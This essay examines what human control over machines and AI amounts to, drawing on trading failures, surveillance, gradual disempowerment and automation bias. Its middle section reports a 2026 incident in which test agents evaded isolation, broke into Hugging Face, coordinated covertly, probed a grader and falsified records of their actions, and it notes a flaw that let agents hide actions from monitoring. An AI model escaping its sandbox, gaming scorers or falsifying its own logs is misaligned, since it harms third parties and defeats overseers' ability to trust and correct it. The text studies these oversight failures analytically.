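Suppose the mayor of the river town investigates only when the flood model forecasts high water. Over 1,000 rainy nights, the river floods 20 times. The model warns on 30 nights, correctly on 15 of them, and misses five floods. If the mayor judges every warning perfectly, she avoids 15 needless evacuations. But she doesn't evacuate the town before the five missed floods, even though she has the power to, because no warning prompts her to investigate.

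The mayor can't help the town on a night when the model gives no warning, however well she judges the warnings she does get. An engineer can help by setting the model to warn at a lower water level. Suppose it then warns on 60 nights and misses only one flood. The mayor now has 41 false alarms to reject instead of 15, but she can act on four more floods. Without the engineer, she could send someone to check the river every rainy night, but few towns would keep that up for long if the model was usually right.

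Adding more checkers does not solve this problem if they all read only the same record. Li and colleagues give the example of a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error became public only after a university researcher alerted the media. To find it, readers had to compare the quotation with the judgment, which nothing in the report prompted them to do.

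### Harm from running the machine at all

Suppose a police force runs face-recognition cameras throughout a city without legal authority. After complaints, the police chief forbids her officers to act on a match. She now has overall control over whether the cameras lead to arrests, but they still record who visited which doctor and who attended which demonstration. Preventing the system's errors would worsen this harm, because a more accurate system recognizes more people. The force can end the harm only by shutting down the cameras and deleting what they recorded.

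The chief is controlling the wrong outcome. If the outcome in question is that the police watch people unlawfully, the machine produces it just by running, so controlling the machine and controlling the outcome are the same thing, as they were at the sluice gate. A promise that a human will make every decision therefore does not answer an objection to surveillance.

### Machines that influence their checkers

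A machine can also influence the people and institutions that are supposed to check it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that people may see a computer interface as a legitimate authority, and that a "moral buffer" may let them distance themselves ethically from their actions. If a ranking program selects the political news that voters see, it may affect who sits in the legislature that could regulate it, so legislators who keep their full authority may still owe their seats to the program. In such cases, someone whose position and information do not depend on the machine must be able to change or stop it.

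Checkers also depend on records, and a machine that can act may alter them. This happened in the summer of 2026.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. The agents acted instead of advising, so nobody could accept or reject their outputs before they took effect.

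METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have grown out of attempts to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. OpenAI says the agents' scores did not improve.

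The agents also falsified some records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and may have missed others. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were, and the tests resumed.

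Hugging Face reacted sooner, and publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Hugging Face had therefore limited the damage without any control over the agents, before OpenAI, which could have stopped them, knew that it needed to.

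OpenAI then stopped much of its own work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

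Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

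The evidence that these repairs worked comes mostly from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

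### Preventing, shutting down and withdrawing

Knight and OpenAI both had all three forms of direct control. The forms differ in what they can prevent and in how early people must use them.

| Form of direct control | What it prevents | When it comes too late | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing errors | Failures that people have foreseen, before they do harm | When the machine fails in a way nobody tested for | Testing, engineering work and delay |
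| Shutting the machine down | Further harm from a failure in progress, even if nobody knows its cause | When the harm is complete before anybody notices and decides | Monitoring, and loss of the service while the machine is off |
| Stopping or withdrawing deployment | Future harm, including harm from a machine that works as designed | When the harm is permanent or people can no longer do without the machine | The machine's benefits, and ground lost to competitors |

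Preventing an error can take very little work. The SEC found that a second look at the installation could have averted Knight's whole failure. But people tend to guard against the kinds of error they have already seen. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly whether its systems could send mistaken orders. Testing can also miss unfamiliar errors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed, so the company paused access to the model.

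A shutdown works even against failures that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to notice them. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Knight's team kept the router running while they looked for the fault. Pausing within an hour would have been soon enough to limit an attack that lasted days, but too late for Knight, whose failure lasted 45 minutes.

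OpenAI estimates that such monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It also claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it tested the system. Late detection also costs money. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing needed to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

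A company that stops or delays deployment may lose ground to competitors that don't. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but rolled back that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that companies should pause for "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. The article adds that market pressure will partly determine how long such efforts last.

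### When nobody can afford to switch the machine off

A right to shut a machine down is of little use when nothing can replace the machine, as with driverless cars in a country where few people can still drive. Suppose a city's ambulance service handles 1,000 calls a day with dispatch software, and a fault sends five ambulances a day to the wrong address. The supervisor is allowed to switch the software off. But her dispatchers have never worked without it, and every ambulance would arrive ten minutes later if they did the job by hand. So she leaves it running, which is probably the right decision.

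Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human dependence among the reasons why a simple off switch may not be enough. They do not treat delegation by itself as a loss of control, since people may keep "replacement options" and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The ambulance service had a replacement option when it bought the software but lost it as the old dispatchers retired, even though the supervisor kept the right to switch the software off.

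Dependence also makes the right less effective as a threat. A supplier that knows the city cannot manage without its software has less reason to hurry with a repair. Knight's staff were in a better position. Their router handled about 1% or somewhat more of trading in listed US shares, so if they had shut it off, the market could have carried on and Knight would have lost some business for a morning.

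The ambulance service could make the right more useful by keeping an earlier version of the software ready, or by having dispatchers practise regularly without software. With practice, the delay might fall from ten minutes to one. The supervisor would then have a real choice between a short delay for everybody and a dangerous one for five people. But practice costs money every year and seems to bring no benefit as long as the software works.

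### Rational transfer or abdication?

The city did nothing obviously foolish when it bought the software, so it is hard to say when, if ever, it gave up too much. In *Computers in control*, the philosopher Kuflik (1999) proposed a test. He argued that people can reasonably defer to a human or computer with greater expertise, but that they abdicate if they give up what he called "background-oversight" responsibility. To keep that responsibility, they must be prepared to review, at least periodically, whether the expert or machine is functioning as they authorized it to, and to take steps to revoke its authority if necessary.

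How someone revokes a machine's authority depends on whether the machine advises or acts. The mayor can revoke the flood model's authority by no longer following its forecasts, even if she has no control over the model. But to revoke the authority of a trading router or a coding agent, someone has to restrict it or switch it off. So for machines that act, Kuflik's test requires direct control.

Knight would have passed a superficial version of the test. Its staff carried out periodic reviews, its chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, and the firm could disconnect the router at any time. But the SEC found that the reviews had not considered whether the router might malfunction. The reviews were also far too infrequent to catch a failure that did its damage in 45 minutes.

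Li and colleagues give a formula for how frequent periodic checks might have to be. Suppose each step of a machine's work is correct with probability at least *p*, provided that the earlier steps were correct. If people want the whole stretch between two checks to be correct with probability at least *t*, they can allow at most ln *t* / ln *p* steps, rounded down, between checks. When *p* is 0.95, they must check every 13 steps if *t* is 0.5, and every two steps if *t* is 0.9. In practice, people seldom know *p* for a new task. And when a single wrong step would do irreversible harm, they have to check before that step, however reliable the machine is.

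In the July incident, OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time. By Kuflik's standard, its mistake was that it oversaw them too little, not that it let them work unattended. Its monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover these tests, and what one team saw in May did not lead the people in charge to stop them. The later pauses revoked authority in exactly the sense Kuflik meant. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. Under Kuflik's argument, people may defer to a machine that oversees other machines, but they would have to review that machine too.

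The ambulance service shows that a transfer can be rational when people make it and later become abdication without anyone making a new decision. Kuflik saw part of this danger when he warned that people magnify their own fallibility if they rely on computers so much that they lose touch with the human experience behind the programs. Even with a yearly review of the software, the city would have needed to check whether its dispatchers could still work without it.

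The police force could meet Kuflik's conditions for oversight of its cameras even though it had no right to authorize them. It could inspect them every month, find that they work exactly as it authorized, and keep the power to switch them off. Kuflik argues separately that it can matter how an outcome comes about and who brings it about. For example, a person should choose a friend's present herself even if a computer would choose more reliably. That argument rules out some uses of a machine however well people oversee it, but it does not establish who may authorize the others, which in the case of the cameras is a question for the law.

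## Can every machine be under control while the outcome is not?

Knight Capital lost its money because its router malfunctioned. A market can also go wrong when trading programs largely do what their owners set them to do, as happened in the United States on 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Every firm could switch off its own programs that afternoon, and many made the fall worse by doing so.

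### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC, which regulates futures markets, and the SEC. It starts with an investor who decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect against falling share prices. The price of these futures follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts the sale at $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and completed the sale in 20 minutes.

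The program limited its sales to 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it sold 9,000 in the next. Other traders can probably absorb that many if they want to own more contracts, but volume can also rise when nobody does. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within seconds and try to hold very little, bought contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Because the selling program measured volume, it kept selling fast while real demand dried up. The official lessons, reprinted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), include a warning that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", which is how easily people can sell without pushing the price down.

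Many firms had also set their systems to pause when prices moved abnormally. This protected each firm, but it removed buyers from the market. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* describes how liquidity disappeared as firms withdrew, until some securities traded at absurd prices. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports, and soon regained most of the loss. Futures prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped all trading in E-minis for five seconds.

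People still dispute how much of the fall the selling program caused. The CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, replied that the market had been unsettled well before the orders arrived, and that the program sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. If his orders mattered, then someone who contributed to the crash did intend to move prices that day, though not necessarily to cause a crash. None of these accounts involves a program that escaped its owner's control.

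Two programs are enough to cause this kind of failure, even if both follow their instructions exactly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) mentions two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a single book cost over $23 million. Suppose the first seller always charges 1% less than the second, to be the cheapest. The second has no copy and would have to buy one from the first, so he always charges 27% more. Each round multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.26, so a $100 book passes $23 million after 54 rounds, and nobody sells a copy.

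### Control as reaching a goal

Chin and colleagues would say that both booksellers had lost control. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not guaranteed, and to achieve them reliably. The entity is whoever sets the goal, which can be a person, a company or a looser group, and the system is whatever the entity uses to reach it. Each bookseller is an entity, and his system includes his pricing program, the website and his stock of books. His control depends on whether he can reliably sell books, not just on whether the program follows his instructions.

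On this account, an entity must meet four requirements to be in control. First, it must be able to set and change its goals. Second, its system must repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Third, the system must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Fourth, the goals of its parts must not conflict with the goal of the whole. The investor in 2010 had trouble with the second requirement because his program sensed volume but took no account of price. The market as a whole failed the fourth because the actions each firm took to protect itself harmed all of them.

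This definition resembles Di Nucci's view of control over his locked bicycle, but it is stricter because people must also be able to change their goals. That brings it close to overall control. Chin and colleagues require more in one respect, because their entity must cope with all the likely obstacles in the world, not only a machine's wrong outputs.

A weakness of Chin and colleagues' definition is that it lets each context settle what counts as plausible and reliable, so people could seem to regain control just by wanting less. A town that can no longer get ambulances within ten minutes could set a goal of thirty. Chin and colleagues can answer that goals form a hierarchy. The town set the ten-minute target because it wanted to save lives, and it now does that less reliably. But if people's deepest goals also change to fit what machines deliver, the definition on its own gives no reason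 to call this a loss of control. Chin and colleagues do worry about such changes, and say recommendation systems may pull people away from what they would endorse on reflection.

### Two responses to three disturbances

The requirement of enough capacity comes from the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in 1956. Roughly stated, the law is that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses.

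Suppose a gardener wants to keep the plants in her greenhouse alive through frost, heat and hail. She can turn on the heating or open the vents, but she has no shutters to protect the glass.

| | Turn on the heating | Open the vents |
|---|---|---|
| **Frost** | Plants survive | Plants freeze |
| **Heat** | Plants wither | Plants survive |
| **Hail** | Glass breaks | Glass breaks |

Each of her two responses deals with only one disturbance, so she has no response to at least one of the three. If the three come equally often, she can save the plants at most two times out of three, however early she notices the danger and however well she chooses. In general, if *n* disturbances each need a different response and she has *r* responses, at least *n* − *r* disturbances will get through. The heating and the vents already do exactly what she sets them to do, so more direct control over them would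 not protect the plants from hail.

A trading firm in the crash was in a similar position. It could keep buying, which might ruin it without halting the fall, or it could withdraw, which deepened the fall. A pause in trading for everyone helped, but only the exchange could impose one. After 2010, regulators added more measures of this kind, including circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite these circuit breakers as an example of how institutions can regulate a new danger.

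A response also helps only if people use it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and only the latter counts towards Ashby's law. If the gardener buys shutters but keeps them in the shed to avoid wearing out the hinges, the hail will still break the glass.

Machines can take away people's control by adding disturbances, even if the machines gain no control themselves. An office that can answer one request for information on time may be unable to meet the legal deadline when 1,000 arrive together. Chin and colleagues describe courts flooded with fake evidence that people made with AI, and research journals flooded with fake submissions. Every program involved may be doing what its user asked, but judges have no more time than before to examine the evidence.

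### Losing influence without losing control of a machine

The same thing might happen to a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that these large systems serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly, and that nothing guarantees this. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Businesses therefore have to produce much of what people want and pay people to produce it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people may matter more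 than the deliberate acts, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

If AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply, the economy will depend less on people. Workers will lose income, and with it their influence as consumers. Strikes will no longer put pressure on employers who have other labour available. Firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't, so even managers who dislike the trend will follow it.

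The argument about the state is similar. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the administration. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from wages and from what workers buy. If a general strike halves both, the government loses 40% of its revenue. If taxes on the profits of AI companies later provide 90%, the same strike costs it 5%, and it can afford to wait for the strike to end. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not face that risk.

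Culture has depended on people too. Harmful ideas have always spread, but a community that adopted sufficiently destructive ones tended to lose out to others, and the ideas often disappeared with it. If AI systems produce, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, ideas could spread without a healthy human community to carry them.

Kulveit and colleagues add that economies and states already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. They also argue that losses in one area spread to others. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can use its profits to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws can bring it more profit. At the end of this process, people might live in comfort but have little say. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI businesses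 would outbid them.

The argument does not require anyone to lose direct control of a machine. Every owner may still be able to correct her system or shut it down. But a company that shuts its system down loses to its competitors, and the economy goes on as before. No owner has overall control of the economy's direction, just as no trading firm had overall control of the market.

### Would people let it happen?

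New technology has usually made people better off, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people shared in the gains because the economy still needed them to do the rest. AI might replace human thinking in every kind of work, in which case the effects of earlier machines would be a poor guide to its effects.

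Kulveit and colleagues also have limited historical evidence for their own side. They point to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. Norway doesn't refute the argument either, because its government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No country has yet managed without its people, so nobody has observed the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

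Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to restrain the economy, or voters to restrain the state, can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again. But they now depend on the government for their living while it depends less on them, so a remedy for their economic weakness weakens them politically. This is a good objection to relying on redistribution alone, but it doesn't show that redistribution makes people worse off than they would be with neither income nor influence.

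Owning shares in AI companies may not be enough for people to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the landed aristocracy in England, which was rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many landowners remained comfortable for generations, so the example is better evidence that people could lose influence than that they would become destitute.

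The argument is that people might notice the process and still not stop it, because each step benefits whoever takes it, and firms and countries that hold back fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, though they think intervention is still possible.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, arguing that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. This does limit Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because its central step would never happen if AI stopped improving while the economy still needed most people. But the argument requires only enough small improvements, not a sudden leap in ability, so a critic would have to show that progress will stop early enough to prevent that step.

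### Can institutions keep up?

Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in charge of them. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because after a method is invented, somebody has to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

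Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's sepsis predictor, for example, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do because they suspect an infection. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that control will stay mainly with people and organizations, and that supervising AI will become a growing part of many jobs.

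*AI is not normal technology* objects that AI could have gradual effects, at least at first, without resembling earlier technologies. Gradual effects also don't rebut Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is gradual from the start. Their real disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether people will keep supervising AI once supervision costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor think that law, liability and bad experiences will make supervision worthwhile, while Kulveit and colleagues think that competition will erode it.

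Klarna, a payments company, provides some evidence for each side. Chin and colleagues report that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, and that Klarna said it did the work of 700 people. But service in unusual cases got worse, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to hire staff again. So a firm that had handed over too much took some of it back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. It did so because its customers were people with money who could go elsewhere, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that pressure to weaken.

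The circuit breakers are better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor. A firm that pauses trading alone may lose money to its rivals, but a rule that makes every firm pause removes that disadvantage. Regulators could impose such a rule because they had authority over the whole American market. Nobody has similar authority over all the countries that compete in AI, so the example is less reassuring about international competition.

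### Living with a technology that nobody can withdraw

When harm has no single cause, switching off any one machine may not prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that people would have to address much of the risk of gradual loss of control downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

Withdrawal may also be impossible because too many people already have the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because these require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, they argue, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They recommend investing in resilience, "the capacity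 of a system to withstand and adapt to harm", and cite how better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws made the internet safer. Restrictions may still delay the spread of a technology, but a defence that relies on a single point of control fails completely once somebody gets past it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. Suppose criminals download a program that imitates any voice and use it to call 1,000 people a month, asking for money in a relative's voice. Nobody can recall the program, but the police can catch enough of the criminals to deter others, which cuts the calls to 800. Banks can hold large transfers until the customer confirms them on another line, which stops 90% of the remaining frauds and leaves 80. A compensation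 fund can then repay three quarters of what the victims lost. The uncompensated loss equals that of 20 successful frauds instead of 1,000, though somebody has to pay for the fund.

The three layers also protect people when one works badly. If the banks stop only half of the frauds, 400 succeed and the uncompensated loss equals that from 100 frauds, which is five times as much as before but still a tenth of the original loss. This assumes that the layers fail independently. If the police, the banks and the fund all use the same program to recognize fake voices, a trick that fools one will fool them all. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to large language models in late 2025, and warn that many institutions could make the same mistake at once.

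Such measures can give a society considerable overall control over fraud, even without direct control over the program. They work less well against irreparable harm. A fund can return stolen money, but it can't bring back people killed by an epidemic, so a society has to put more effort into avoidance and defence in such cases. Gradual disempowerment could also weaken the courts, banks and governments that are supposed to provide this protection.

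### Who would hold such control?

In this example, the police, the banks and the fund each control only part of the losses from voice fraud, and they achieve much more together than any of them could alone. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that resilience needs many decision makers to work together, and they call American policy's record so far underwhelming. A government that can't coordinate its agencies may find it easier to ban a product than to prepare hospitals, schools and power companies for its misuse.

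The difficulty is greater for humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues note that humanity has no central authority and no designed control loop. They still think it can act as one entity, citing the ozone layer as an example. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is gradually recovering. This is encouraging, but governments succeeded through direct control, by withdrawing the chemicals, so it is weaker evidence of whether they could coordinate as well when they have to live with a technology.

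Even if humans control the outcome, it may matter a great deal which humans do. A government that uses AI to predict and prevent every protest might have excellent control over what happens in the country, while its citizens have hardly any. To share overall control, citizens must be able to choose a different policy and have officials carry it out. They also need to find out in time if they are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this loss, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, or how complicated laws have become.

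Elections might not reveal that people have lost control of their laws. Kulveit and colleagues describe a situation in which people still vote and politicians still sign the laws, but the politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. The politicians could reject any of this advice, but they control the laws only if they are still able to judge it.

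## Does a person who decides after seeing the machine's output control the outcome?

A politician who asks an AI system which laws to pass can reject its advice, but she may be unable to tell when she should. Many officials, doctors and managers already work in a milder version of that position. A program suggests a decision, a person approves or changes it, and the organization tells the public that a human decides. That person has the formal authority to depart from the program's output, but controlling the outcome also requires being able to decide differently when the output is wrong, which people often can't do.

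*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes several reasons why a person who makes the final decision may still defer to the machine. An operator may fear overruling a recommendation that later proves correct. If the system works with highly specialized data, she may feel unqualified to dispute it. Police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm in 2017 that classified suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the algorithm.

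People can also understand a problem without having the authority to correct it. In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

The Durham officers may still have been in control even though they frequently followed their algorithm. Suppose two officers each decide 1,000 cases with a tool that is wrong in 50 of them. One officer examines every case and departs from the tool in exactly those 50. The other departs from it in 50 cases that she picks at random, so on average she corrects 2.5 of its errors and overturns 47.5 of its correct outputs. Both officers follow the tool in 95% of cases, but only the first can tell when it is wrong.

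The second officer decides each case, but she can't tell the machine's wrong outputs from its right ones, so she has little control over whether the right suspects go free. To find out which officer a real person resembles, researchers have to know which outputs were wrong and what that person did about them.

### Why reliable machines are hard to oversee

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with asking people to supervise automatic systems. Engineers often install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, then ask the person to judge whether its decisions are acceptable, although they have already concluded that the person's judgement is not good enough for the task.

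Researchers have since applied this argument to AI that advises judges, doctors and officials. They trace what they call the control problem to four human weaknesses. People may be unable to follow a machine that is very fast or complicated. They cannot watch attentively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. They lose skills they no longer practise. And they come to assume that a reliable machine is right, so they grow complacent and follow its output instead of checking for themselves, which is known as automation bias.

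People understandably become complacent about a machine that is rarely wrong. An official who catches a program in a mistake every morning will keep checking it. If it makes one mistake a year, nearly all her checks confirm its output, and she has other work to do, so she checks less and is less likely to notice the mistake when it comes. In studies of automation, people do generally catch a larger share of a system's failures when the system is less reliable. Experts seem to be as prone to complacency as novices, and warning people about the danger does little to reduce it. In one experiment, participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy, but reviewers of the field do not consider that result conclusive.

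The researchers allow an exception for machines that are nearly perfect and far better than people at the task. Few drivers supervise their automatic gearbox, and hardly anyone suffers because of it. If a machine makes one error in 100 decisions and its overseer catches half the errors, 5,000 remain after a million decisions. A machine that makes one error in 100,000 decisions leaves only 10, even if nobody checks it.

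The second machine is safer, but nobody controls the outcome in those 10 cases. That hardly matters if the errors are clumsy gear changes, but if they are prison sentences, the 10 prisoners need someone who can discover and reverse the error. Somebody also has to check whether the machine is as good as people think. Officials in Washington, D.C., used one risk assessment system for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, apparently because people had long assumed it had been rigorously validated.

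Complacency does most harm when a machine is good but not nearly perfect, as most machines that advise on important decisions are. The researchers recommend dividing such decisions so that the machine handles only the parts it does almost without error, and a person does the rest herself instead of watching the machine do it. New Zealand's public accident insurer, which receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, designed its claims software this way. The software can accept a simple claim, such as one for stitching a cut, but it cannot refuse any. It passes complicated or doubtful claims to staff.

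The insurer's staff therefore have overall control over refusals, but none over the claims the program accepts, because they never see those claims. The insurer can tolerate this because a wrong acceptance costs it some money, whereas a wrong refusal could leave an injured person without treatment or income.

Another idea is to show overseers deliberate errors, known as catch trials, to keep them alert. A hospital might add ten false results to a pathologist's list each month and tell her afterwards which ones they were. Researchers don't yet know how well this works. Even if it didn't make her more alert, the hospital would learn how often she follows a wrong output, which her ordinary work seldom reveals.

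### Testing people with wrong advice

In 2023, the journal *Radiology* published an experiment that worked much like a catch trial. According to the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions for how to classify them, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. In the published results, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

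These radiologists had another action available and the authority to take it, and the mammogram gave them independent evidence. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced of them were right less than half the time. A person can fail to use an ability she has, so one such error proves little. But when trained people make it this often, their ability to decide differently is probably much weaker than their authority suggests. Experience helped a good deal, though, so people can develop this ability.

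People can also lose skill after they start working with a machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It looked only at the 1,443 examinations that doctors did without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

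The study compared results over time and was not a randomized trial, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the decline. The team also did not test whether the doctors missed the AI's errors. But a doctor who sees less on her own has less independent information for noticing what the AI has overlooked. If the decline is real, the doctors lost some control over the diagnosis even though their authority over it did not change.

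### Accuracy, advice-taking and the feeling of control

Most research on people who decide with AI measures whether AI improves their decisions. The best-known summary is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled over a hundred experiments. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (reported in *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). They lost accuracy in decision tasks but gained in tasks where they created something. The combination also tended to do worse when the AI was better than the people, and better when it wasn't.

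Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases, a program in 90, and the doctor with the program's advice in 86. Vaccaro and colleagues would count this as a loss because the program alone did better, even though the doctor improved. She could have been more accurate still by giving up all control, since copying every output would have made her right in 90 cases.

Newer studies examine real decisions outside the laboratory. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received an algorithm's risk assessment in some criminal cases but not in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the algorithm's recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate.

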